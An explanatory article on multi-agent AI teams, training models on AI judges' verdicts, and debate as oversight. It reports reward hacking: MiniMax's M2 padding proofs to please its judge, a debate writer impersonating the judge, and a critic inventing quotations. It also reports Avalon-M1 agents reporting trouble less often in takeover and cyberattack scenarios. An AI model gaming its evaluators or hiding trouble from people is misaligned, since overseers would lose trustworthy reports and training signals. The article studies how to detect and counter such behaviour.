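The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem "has apparently been settled" and promised an unhurried evaluation. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) said the problem "may finally have been resolved". Gusev and Bernal Neira reported in late September that independent review of the 166-page proof was incomplete, including the check that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended theorem. The written proof therefore remains unverified, though the theorem itself has considerable support.

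### Did it need 10,000 agents?

Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent AI at OpenAI, doubts that the number of agents mattered most. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said in a podcast interview that the newsletter Understanding AI quotes. He gave most of the credit to the model, and said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well but that OpenAI hadn't tried it because such runs cost so much.

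Brown was playing down his own speciality, which makes the remark more believable. But without a comparison run, the 10% figure is only his impression. It's also unclear what dividing the credit would mean. Understanding AI suggests he may mean a single copy of the model would have found the proof eventually. If "eventually" means several years, the group was essential to having a proof in September, even though the model supplied all the mathematical ability.

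To find out what a group adds, you need something to compare it with, and a single agent is the wrong choice. Suppose one agent solves a problem in 10% of its attempts. Ten agents that never communicate will solve it at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. In general, N independent attempts that each succeed with probability p have a chance of

1 − (1 − p)^N

of producing at least one success. Now suppose a team of ten cooperating agents solves the problem 60% of the time. The team looks six times better than one agent, yet it's worse than ten separate attempts. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, therefore hold that a group is worth having only if it beats the best of N independent attempts at the same cost.

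The same comparison works for scores. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of five runs that score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. On average, one run picked at random scores 5.4 and the better of two scores 7.1, while the best of all five scores 9, all without any cooperation between the runs.

This baseline needs a reliable way to recognise the best attempt. Lean can check a proof, and a stopwatch can show which program is fastest. Research reports have no equivalent test, so another AI or a person has to choose, and may choose badly. Independent attempts also won't help if a task involves more material than any one agent can read. That may be why Research did so well on the board-member question, but we can't tell from Anthropic's comparison, which tested it against a single agent and not against several independent attempts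 at the same cost.

### What the experiments found

Anthropic's later tests suggest that extra agents mainly save time. According to Understanding AI's report on the Claude Opus 5.5 system card (the technical document released with the model), going from one agent to ten brought the largest improvement, and adding more brought much smaller gains. In a two-hour run, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

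Similar evidence comes from *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to work as an organisation, with a lead agent that can hire up to eight specialists. On a hard test of mathematical proofs, the organisation scored 39.0% and a single agent 23.8%. But a single agent allowed as many tokens as the organisation recovered about four fifths of the organisation's average advantage across the benchmarks. Eight independent agents, with a selector to choose among their answers, also reached similar scores. The organisation's clearer advantage was speed. The researchers calculated that it would finish about three times as fast as the single agent with the larger budget and nearly twice as fast as the eight independent agents. The organisation gave no benefit on coding.

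Wang and colleagues found more evidence for cooperation. They compared three ways of using 100 agents: 100 separate attempts, ten teams of ten, or one team of 100. Each agent ran on an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, for 12 hours. The tasks included speeding up code and writing formal proofs, and an automatic scorer evaluated every attempt. Team members could post and read notes in a shared forum, and nobody assigned the work.

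The best of ten teams beat the best of 100 lone agents on 10 of 12 tasks. The gap was largest on tasks where lone agents rarely made progress. On one task, formalising a piece of advanced mathematics, the best lone agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8. The researchers also tried a single team of 100 agents on four tasks. Ten small teams beat it on all four, by 8% to 30%, and the best of 100 lone agents beat it on two. On all four tasks, a single team scored lower with 100 agents than with 64.

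The explanation is mostly arithmetic. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, the expected best of N attempts is

μ + σ × a(N)

where a(N) is the average highest value among N draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0 for one draw, about 1.54 for ten and about 2.51 for 100. On a task that involved classifying points in a network, lone agents had a mean of 52.1 and a spread of 11.8, so the expected best of 100 is about 82. Teams of ten had a mean of 79.0 and a spread of 8.5, which gives about 92 for the best of ten teams. Cooperation raises the average, and separate teams still allow for some luck. One large team gets a single draw, so it gains nothing from luck, and its average has to make up the whole difference.

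The formula predicts a 13% advantage for the teams on this task, and the measured advantage was 17%. It correctly predicted the direction of the difference on nine of the 12 tasks. The measurements are somewhat limited because the researchers ran only ten teams of ten per task, so the score for "the best of ten teams" comes from a single set of teams.

On the classification task, adding a second agent helped more than giving one agent more time. Extending a single agent's session from 6 hours to 12 raised its average score from 52.0 to 52.7, while two cooperating agents working 6 hours each, at the same cost, raised it by 5.4 points. A paper of 17 September 2026 from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, summarised by Understanding AI, also found that teams scored higher on certain benchmarks than individual agents with plenty of time and resources. On one task, only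 the team finished. Teams helped most on long tasks where the agents could check their progress along the way.

These results conflict less than they seem to. When one agent could do the job alone, a group mostly saves time. A group can also do better work when a lone agent tends to get stuck and others can confirm a partial result before building on it. Navier–Stokes may have been such a problem. If the agents did build on one another's partial results, the group may deserve more than a tenth of the credit, but nobody has tested this.

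### Training models to work together

Until recently, models weren't very good at working together. Brown said that OpenAI's earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. According to his account in Understanding AI, OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages, and encourages them to reach objectives together. He called this "a very difficult thing to train" and attributed the success mainly to more general and powerful models, but gave few details.

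Jha and colleagues have published an example of such training. Several copies of one small model work on the same problem, each with a tool for messaging the others. If any copy finds the answer, the whole team earns a reward, minus up to a quarter for the tokens the team used. Eight teams attempt each problem separately, and reinforcement learning makes the better teams' output, including their messages, more likely. An agent can therefore earn a reward for a message that helps another agent succeed, even if it never finds the answer itself.

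In one test, agents searched a branching set of rooms for an exit. Training cut repeated work by nearly half, and the teams beat the best of N independent agents by up to 9.4 percentage points. When the researchers rewarded each agent only for its own success, cooperation broke down. Searching a maze is very different from solving a fluid dynamics problem, and these models were tiny by current standards.

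Whether a lead agent helps also seems to depend on training. When Zarov and colleagues put two models that lacked their training into the same organisation, each scored lower than it did alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Wang and colleagues likewise found that their teams did worse when one agent assigned the work. Anthropic's advice to start with a lead agent may still be right for work such as going through a list of companies, which is easier to divide in advance than a hard proof. But these results help explain the interest in arrangements without a leader, such as the 45-agent experiment that Anthropic ran in August 2026.

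Rewarding agents for a shared result may weaken oversight. In simulated tests of the *Avalon-M1* model, agents at every stage of training almost always refused to take harmful actions. But as training went on, they became less likely to report trouble to people in two of three scenarios, one about an AI takeover and one about a cyberattack. The researchers suspect this happened because training didn't reward reporting to anyone outside the group, though they didn't test that explanation.

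### How much time do extra agents save?

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, borrows a formula that economists use for human teams. In his version, as Understanding AI describes it, N agents work N^λ times as fast as one, where λ (lambda) measures how well the task divides. A group of 100 agents finishes 100 times as fast as one agent if λ is 1, but no faster if λ is 0. Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter because people who work on the same thing get in each other's way.

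If one agent needs time T, N agents need T / N^λ. Their total labour is N times that, or T × N^(1 − λ). Ord estimates λ at between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, close to the estimates for human teams. At λ = 0.6, 100 agents finish about 16 times (100^0.6) sooner than one agent would and use about 6.3 times the total labour.

| Agents | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.7 |
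|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times sooner, 3.2 times the labour | 4.0 times sooner, 2.5 times the labour | 5.0 times sooner, 2.0 times the labour |
| 100 | 10 times sooner, 10 times the labour | 16 times sooner, 6.3 times the labour | 25 times sooner, 4.0 times the labour |
| 1,000 | 32 times sooner, 32 times the labour | 63 times sooner, 16 times the labour | 126 times sooner, 7.9 times the labour |
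| 10,000 | 100 times sooner, 100 times the labour | 251 times sooner, 40 times the labour | 631 times sooner, 16 times the labour |

As a rough illustration, if λ were 0.6 for the Navier–Stokes effort, one agent would have needed about two and a half years to do what 10,000 agents did in 88 hours. With 1,000 agents, the work would have taken about 15 days and used 40% as many agent-hours. That fits Brown's guess that a smaller group might have managed, if a two-week wait was acceptable. But Ord's estimate is for another model, and nobody has shown that the same λ holds for 10,000 agents.

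The formula also assumes that one agent working alone would eventually finish and that every extra agent helps. The teams that got worse as they grew from 64 to 100 agents violate the second assumption. But λ could rise as developers get better at training agents to cooperate. Brown doesn't expect groups of agents to make AI research 100 times faster any time soon, but he didn't rule out their making it three times faster.

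The formula leaves out the time people need to read the results. Gusev and Bernal Neira set groups of ordinary coding agents to work on five areas of optimization theory and physical science, with no scientific ideas to start from. Within weeks the agents had produced a large collection of notes, draft papers and formal proofs. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and they estimate that reviewing the rest properly would take them months.

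## Training a model on another AI's verdicts: Constitutional AI and its successors

To teach a chatbot which answers people prefer, developers paid workers to compare tens of thousands of pairs of answers, and this human review was a bottleneck in training. In December 2022, Anthropic researchers gave part of the job to an AI. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), they had a model judge which of two answers was less harmful according to written principles, then used its verdicts to train another model.

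Besides saving labour, Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests and explain why. The workers who labelled data for Anthropic's earlier assistant had rewarded evasive replies to such requests, so that assistant often gave canned refusals.

### How Constitutional AI works

The method starts with an assistant that people have trained only to be helpful, so it complies with almost any request. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant recommends an app. The researchers' software then prompts the model to criticise what is harmful in its answer, and then to rewrite it. The new version advises against the hacking. The software repeats this process four times for each request, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time.

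The researchers then trained a fresh model to imitate the rewrites, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did about as well when asked directly for a rewrite. The researchers kept the criticisms because they make the process easier for people to follow.

In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful request. A separate feedback model, the judge, receives both answers and one principle from a second set of 16. One such principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The judge answers a multiple-choice question, and the researchers record the probability it assigns to each option.

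This gave them 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. They added 135,296 comparisons in which people had picked the more helpful answer, and trained a preference model on the whole set. A preference model gives each answer a score, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

### From comparisons to scores

The comparisons only show which of two answers won, so the preference model needs a rule that connects wins to scores. The usual one is

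P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

where s_A and s_B are the two scores and e is about 2.718. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If A scores 1 point more than B, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 gives A a 73% chance of winning. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the preference model until its predicted probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

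The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction. A high score therefore means that an answer tends to beat the alternatives, which may all be bad.

The labels can also be probabilities. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, it nearly always gave one answer a probability close to 100%. A label of 99% corresponds to a score difference of about 4.6, and models trained on such labels gave extreme answers. Bai and colleagues got better results by forcing the labels to stay between 40% and 60%, which keeps the difference to at most 0.4.

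### Where people still came in

People did more than write the list of principles, which the paper's abstract describes as the only human oversight. That description is roughly true of the harmlessness labels. But people also wrote 42,496 of the harmful requests (a model generated the other 140,335), made all the helpfulness comparisons, including those used to train the assistant that the method starts from, and wrote examples to show the judge how to do its job.

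The researchers describe their choice of principles as "fairly ad hoc." They revised some principles after overtrained models became harsh or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful requests. This behavior was an early, mild case of a model overdoing what its preference model rewarded.

Workers who compared the finished models judged those trained on AI feedback less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human feedback. The models trained on AI feedback were also almost never evasive. But the researchers told these workers to prefer a reasoned refusal over an evasive one if both were equally harmless, while the workers who had supplied the older training labels had no such instruction. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better instructions and not from replacing people with an AI.

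### From chatbot answers to proofs

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared AI feedback with human feedback on summarising text, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The two did about equally well on all three. AI feedback could improve a model even when the judge was an exact copy of the model as it was at the start of training. They also found that having the judge score answers directly during reinforcement learning, without a preference model, worked better than the standard version of AI feedback.

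These results are for 2023 models on tasks where an ordinary reader can usually tell a good answer from a bad one. Since then, developers have given AI judges harder tasks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, describes how AI feedback grew from a substitute for human preference labels into rewards based on rubrics. The judge scores an answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a particular task, and the score becomes the reward. This lets developers use reinforcement learning where no program can check the answer.

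Mathematical proofs in ordinary prose are a demanding case. For DeepSeekMath-V2, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a generator to write proofs, a verifier to criticise them and a meta-verifier to check the criticisms (*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, 2026). *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a verifier trained on scores from a meta-verifier, which rated each criticism by how well it agreed with human experts' verdicts. The finished system checks every proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes all eight checks.

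Repeated checks help when the verifier detects a flaw only some of the time. If each check has an independent 30% chance of catching an error, eight checks catch it 94% of the time (1 − 0.7^8). Repeating the check doesn't help if the verifier can't recognize the error at all.

### How MiniMax's model learned to please its judge

MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, trained its M2 generation of models to write proofs using a single judge that scored each proof against a rubric. The training appeared to be going well for several hundred rounds. In *MaxProof*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe what they found when they examined the proofs.

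The proofs had grown from about 3,500 characters to about 10,000. By the end, more than 80% followed the same template, with numbered steps, a "Verification" section and a final-answer block, even on problems where that made no mathematical sense. Phrases such as "it can be shown" appeared where the hard part of the argument belonged. The judge rarely flagged these gaps, because the surrounding text was correct and contained the rubric's keywords. The model had also learned which phrasings this judge scored highly and which errors it tended not to penalize.

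MiniMax's *MaxProof*, a blog post about the same work, adds that the share of proofs opening with "We are given" rose from about 10% to 90%. MiniMax also had an independent scorer grade the proofs. The share of proofs that the training judge rated at least 0.7 out of 1 but the independent scorer rated at most 0.3 rose from 2.9% to 8.0%.

The judge's mistakes were much more common among proofs with perfect scores. Chen and colleagues took 30 of these proofs from steps 200 to 250 of training and gave them to a second judge, with the same problems, reference solutions and rubrics. The second judge rated 17% correct, 50% partly correct and 33% incorrect.

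The second judge seems to have been an AI as well, and it made mistakes of its own. One problem calls a positive whole number n unlucky if no whole numbers x and y greater than 1 satisfy

n = (x² − 1) / (y² − 1)

M2 wrote that every odd square from 9 upwards is unlucky, and its only justification was that the alternative "leads to contradictions". The second judge gave 9 = (5² − 1)/(2² − 1) as a counterexample, but that fraction equals 8, and 9 is unlucky. M2's claim first fails at 225, which equals (26² − 1)/(2² − 1). So the second judge was right to reject the proof but gave a false reason. It also gave "no" as the answer to a 2010 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problem about moving coins between boxes. The official answer is yes, as M2 had written.

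Chen and colleagues repeat both mistakes in their own commentary. The two proofs did lack their central steps, so neither deserved full marks, and the drift in length and wording doesn't depend on the second judge. But the figures of 17%, 50% and 33% are rough at best.

Testing a judge on a fixed set of answers may not reveal this weakness. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), researchers used a small fine-tuned judge to train a model on mathematics problems. After about 450 rounds, the judge's scores had drifted far from those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model used as an independent check. Neither the same judge without fine-tuning nor a simple rule-based checker showed this drift. A judge given extra training for its job can evidently still be the easiest one to exploit.

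### The repair and its results

A judge's false approvals do more damage in training than its false rejections. In MiniMax's version of reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of proofs for each problem, and what counts is how each proof compares with the rest:

advantage = (score − group average) / group spread

Suppose all four proofs in a group deserve 3 points out of 7, but the judge gives one of them 7. The average is 4 and the spread (the standard deviation) is about 1.7, so the overrated proof has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. Because a positive advantage makes similar proofs more likely, the model learns to write more proofs like the overrated one. If one proof instead deserves 7 and the judge gives all four 3, the scores are identical, and MiniMax's newer system discards the group. The model then can't learn from the good proof, but the judge's mistake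 doesn't teach it anything false.

For its next generation, M3, MiniMax therefore designed the judging to avoid false approvals, even if that meant rejecting more good proofs. Fixed rules give a score of zero to empty, repetitive or overlong answers. Another model then strips out stock openings, step headings and verification sections. Three judges score what is left, two with the rubric and one without, and the lowest score becomes the reward.

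If each of the three judges approved 8% of bad proofs and their mistakes were independent, all three would approve a bad proof about 0.05% of the time (0.08^3). If they all overlooked the same flaws, the rate would stay at 8%. The true rate is probably somewhere in between, since MiniMax's three judges are different configurations of two models. Using more judges also makes a good proof more likely to get a low score from at least one of them. If each judge independently rejected 10% of good proofs, 27% of good proofs would get at least one low score.

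M3 scored 27 of 42 points on the 2025 IMO and 26 of 42 on the 2026 US olympiad with one attempt at each problem. A search procedure called MaxProof raised its scores to 35 and 36, above the human gold-medal threshold on both. The search starts with 32 proofs. M3 checks them itself, then repairs or rewrites the most promising ones for up to ten rounds. At the end, M3 compares the leading candidates in pairs to choose one.

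The gains of 8 and 10 points come from this search. The same trained model produced both sets of scores, so they don't show how much the new judging improved the training. Experts provided more direct evidence when they confirmed that all nine submitted proofs with full marks were complete and correct. But nine is a small sample, and the search had already checked those proofs many times.

On one US problem, the search found a proof worth 6 points but submitted one worth 2, because M3 chose the worse proof for its style in the final comparison. The strict judging also seems to have made M3's proofs of the easier problems laborious. They were correct but argued exhaustively case by case, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a reward that favours whichever proof is hardest to fault.

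### Judges that favour text like their own

A judge may also prefer its own answers. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model's own answer may actually be the best one. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several attempts to separate bias from answer quality, including tests on tasks with checkable answers.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a model ranks its own answer to a medical question with how outside judges rank the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the outside judges did, and favoured answers from other models in its family by about the same amount. Removing the scoring rubric left the bias in place for seven of the eight judges. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names does little to prevent it.

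In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models chose sets of constraints for a story from a shared list, then judged one another's choices rather than prose. The models showed no self-preference when the source was hidden. Labelling a set as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

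The two studies disagree about what labels do, perhaps because a medical answer gives the judge much more information than a list of constraints does. Their results on blind judging are easier to reconcile. A judge seems to favour its own answers because of something in the text, such as familiar wording or reasoning, and Chae and colleagues had removed most of that.

This affects published scores as well as training. MiniMax used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to grade one proof-writing test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first with 90.9, and M3 scored 67.4. Family preference may have widened that gap a little, though it is unlikely to explain most of it.

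Adding judges from other families should reduce this bias, but it won't remove habits that all the judges share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that AI judges' ratings of wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with text length, against 0.44 for human raters. People apparently distinguish long texts from wordy ones better than AI judges do, and averaging the ratings of several AI judges would not correct this shared weakness.

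### Is AI feedback worth the risk?

The first argument for AI feedback is its lower cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, concludes that AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks such as summarising and dialogue for much less money. A developer that changes a principle can also have the AI judge relabel every comparison, without having to hire people again.

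Written principles are also easier to inspect, because anyone can read 16 principles but nobody can work out what tens of thousands of human labels add up to by reading them. Still, a published principle is a limited guide to how the trained model will behave, because the judge has to decide what a wise and friendly person would say. M2 learned to satisfy its judge without doing the mathematics, even though the judge had a written rubric for every problem.

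An AI judge's consistency is useful, but it also means the judge repeats its mistakes. Human labellers have biases too, as Anthropic's evasive assistant showed, but different people make partly different mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many comparisons. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. Nobody would notice this in any one comparison. Over 10,000 such pairs, though, chance alone would move the result by only about half a percentage point, so the preference model can easily learn the bias and add about 0.2 points to the longer answer's score. Reinforcement learning then favours extra length in every answer the model writes.

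Errors can also spread from one model to the next. MiniMax trained M3 to imitate the verdicts of its three-judge system, then combined proof writing, checking and repair in one model. Chen and colleagues see the shared standard as an advantage because it keeps the three skills consistent. But if the original judges missed some kind of flaw, M3 may write proofs with that flaw, approve them and fail to fix them.

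The best protection is probably to keep collecting a small number of human verdicts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a panel of AI judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 individual rubric decisions in each field. Measured against the experts' "fail" labels, the panel's unanimous verdicts scored about 80 out of 100 on macro-F1, a standard measure of agreement. That may be good enough to replace much of the routine labelling, but it leaves plenty of disagreement for a model to exploit over a long training run. The statistical review describes methods for correcting a large set of AI labels with a small set of human ones.

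Such checks only work if people can tell whether an answer is right. For questions where they can't, researchers have proposed that two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge that knows less than either.

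## Two AIs argue before a weaker judge: debate as supervision

Suppose an AI has written a program so long that no grader can tell whether it works. A developer still has to score the program to train the AI, and a grader who can't see the errors will reward whatever looks right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding a second AI of equal ability that is rewarded for exposing the first one's errors. The grader then only has to settle the points on which the two disagree.

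### How the game works

Two copies of a model receive a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. The developer uses the verdicts as zero-sum rewards in reinforcement learning, and the trained model can later answer questions without a debate. The original rules let both copies give the same answer, though many later experiments assign them opposite sides.

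The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If so, telling the truth is the winning strategy, and training should push both copies towards it. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

Debates can be short because they follow one line of argument. For example, a judge may need to know how many entries in a factory's safety log record an injury, but have no time to read all 1,024 one-sentence entries. One AI, the claimant, says 212, but the true number is 213. The other AI, the challenger, disputes the figure. The claimant must then give a count for each half of the log, and says 120 and 92. The judge checks that these add up to 212. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too, and the challenger disputes the second, which should be 93.

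The claimant divides the 92 in the same way, and the challenger again picks a half with a false count. After ten splits, a single entry remains: "Fitter treated for burns to left hand." The claimant is committed to saying that this entry records no injury. The judge reads the entry and rules for the challenger.

If the claimant had given true counts throughout, every split would have led to an entry it had described correctly, and the challenger would have lost. A log of a million entries would need only 20 splits.

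Ordinary disputes rarely divide so neatly, but they can narrow in a similar way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical dispute between an AI that wrote a large change to a program and an AI reviewing it. The reviewer says that one function returns a wrong value, the writer traces through the function, and the reviewer disputes one step. Eventually they disagree only about which version of a library the company runs. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

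### What the theory proves

Irving and colleagues describe the judge as a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, the judge can answer only the questions it can solve in that time. If one AI gives it a solution to check, it can also settle the problems in a class called NP, such as whether a school can draw up a timetable without clashes.

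With two opposing AIs and enough turns, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They include perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. The correct answer is "yes" exactly when

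∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

where q is the question, the x's are the debaters' statements and H is the judge's verdict. In words, the claimant has an opening statement such that, whatever the challenger replies, the claimant has a further statement, and so on, until the judge says yes.

This result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never errs on the small question at the end. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning would find perfect play. Irving and colleagues offer the result as an analogy.

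They also ran a small experiment in which an image classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing pixels to reveal, accuracy rose to 88.9%. The lying program had to name its false digit in advance, and when this rule was dropped, the honest program won only 74.4% of the time. Neither program could fake a pixel, whereas a debater using ordinary language can make false claims.

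### Early experiments with language models

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave the debaters a science-fiction story, typically about 7,000 tokens long, and hid it from the judge. Over three rounds, each debater defended one of two answers to a question about the story. They could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge asked it questions.

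| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

When Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive arguments from several drafts, AI judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) also found that training models to win debates made AI judges more accurate, while training consultants to persuade did not.

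But the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment lacked the story itself, so a debater could help just by quoting the right passage. A supervisor may instead have all the evidence but be unable to follow the reasoning. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side. However, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports, in a review of earlier work, that debate didn't consistently beat a judge answering alone when the debaters had no information the judge lacked.

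### When does a critic help?

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) showed the judge the whole problem and didn't make any model defend an answer it would have rejected. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic decided whether to agree with it. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, hearing both rather than only the proposer raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 points. In the other two pairings, it made no difference.

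Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In those pairings, the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. MiniMax's training showed that approving wrong solutions does more damage than rejecting right ones.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and rebuttals made no measurable difference. This fits poorly with the theory, in which many rounds of narrowing the dispute let the judge decide questions beyond its own ability, though one good objection may have been enough to settle these problems. The conditions for success are also uncertain because there were only five pairings. A June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), stresses instead that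 the judge must exceed a threshold of ability.

Carro and colleagues tested 507 human judges across five experiments. Participants read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 about unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, and roughly half started with a mistaken belief about them. In the main debate experiment, 41.3% chose the right statement beforehand and 57.6% afterwards. Consultancy left accuracy almost unchanged, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

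This is weaker support for debate than it looks. If debate had only made readers unsure enough to guess at random, their accuracy would still have risen from 41.3% to about 50%, which is about half the improvement. The consultancy group started near 50%, so it could not have gained in this way. With roughly 100 people per experiment, the margin of error is also around ten points, so 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing.

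Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

### Training the debaters

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, but most of these experiments used models that were already trained and had them debate only to help a judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as judge. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

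In the ordinary version, the model wrote solutions and the judge scored them. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against each solution. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and if six votes favoured it, the writer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the writer soon learned to game the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks in which it impersonated the judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near the peak. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap:

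(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The two-point gain is small, but the steadiness is more useful because a developer without the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The critic also gamed the judge. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also cut explanations that might have helped the judge. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because it earned more reward by getting them rejected.

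When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the writer reply brought accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge. Rebuttals may therefore matter more in training, where a critic has time to learn tricks, than they did in Elasky and colleagues' tests. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will by default teach players to game the judge unless developers restrict them. With judges like these, it doesn't seem to be reliably harder to lie than to refute a lie.

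### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the safety-log example, the challenger knew which half contained the false count. If it knew only the correct total, perhaps from insurance records, it would have to guess at each split. With one miscounted entry, it would reach that entry once in 1,024 debates on average. In the rest, the judge would see a correct entry and side with the claimant.

An AI could read the log, but some flaws are hard even for a very capable AI to find. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. A quick test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has no prime factors below some chosen number and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but an opponent could reliably identify the false one only if it could factor the number.

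A judge could probably learn to distrust that argument. Barnes and Christiano were more troubled by debates between people about physics problems, including one about icebergs. A dishonest debater would repeatedly choose a reasonable-sounding subclaim that had about a 50% chance of being true if their answer was wrong. After enough of these, the debater had many false premises to build on, and the opponent couldn't find the decisive error.

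The judge can't reject every long argument of this kind, because honest arguments can look much the same. Even in a dishonest argument, any step the judge checks is almost always correct. The PSPACE result avoids this problem only by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that, with realistic debaters, we can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold up despite a few flaws.

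### Making the prover find the error

One reply, called doubly-efficient debate, requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. This leaves debaters nowhere to hide a flaw, but it also brings back much of the work that debate was meant to save.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change who has to find the error. In their version, a prover splits its claim into subclaims, and an estimator states how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller subclaims until human judgement settles the last one. If the prover says that the last estimate is too low, it earns

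truth − estimate

where truth is 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one. The estimator loses the same amount.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover calls one of these estimates too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, which averages to zero. The estimator can still maintain that exactly one subclaim is false, so it doesn't have to accept the overall claim. The prover's only other reward comes at the start and rises with the estimator's confidence in the prover's answer. The prover therefore gains nothing by hiding a flaw where even it can't find it.

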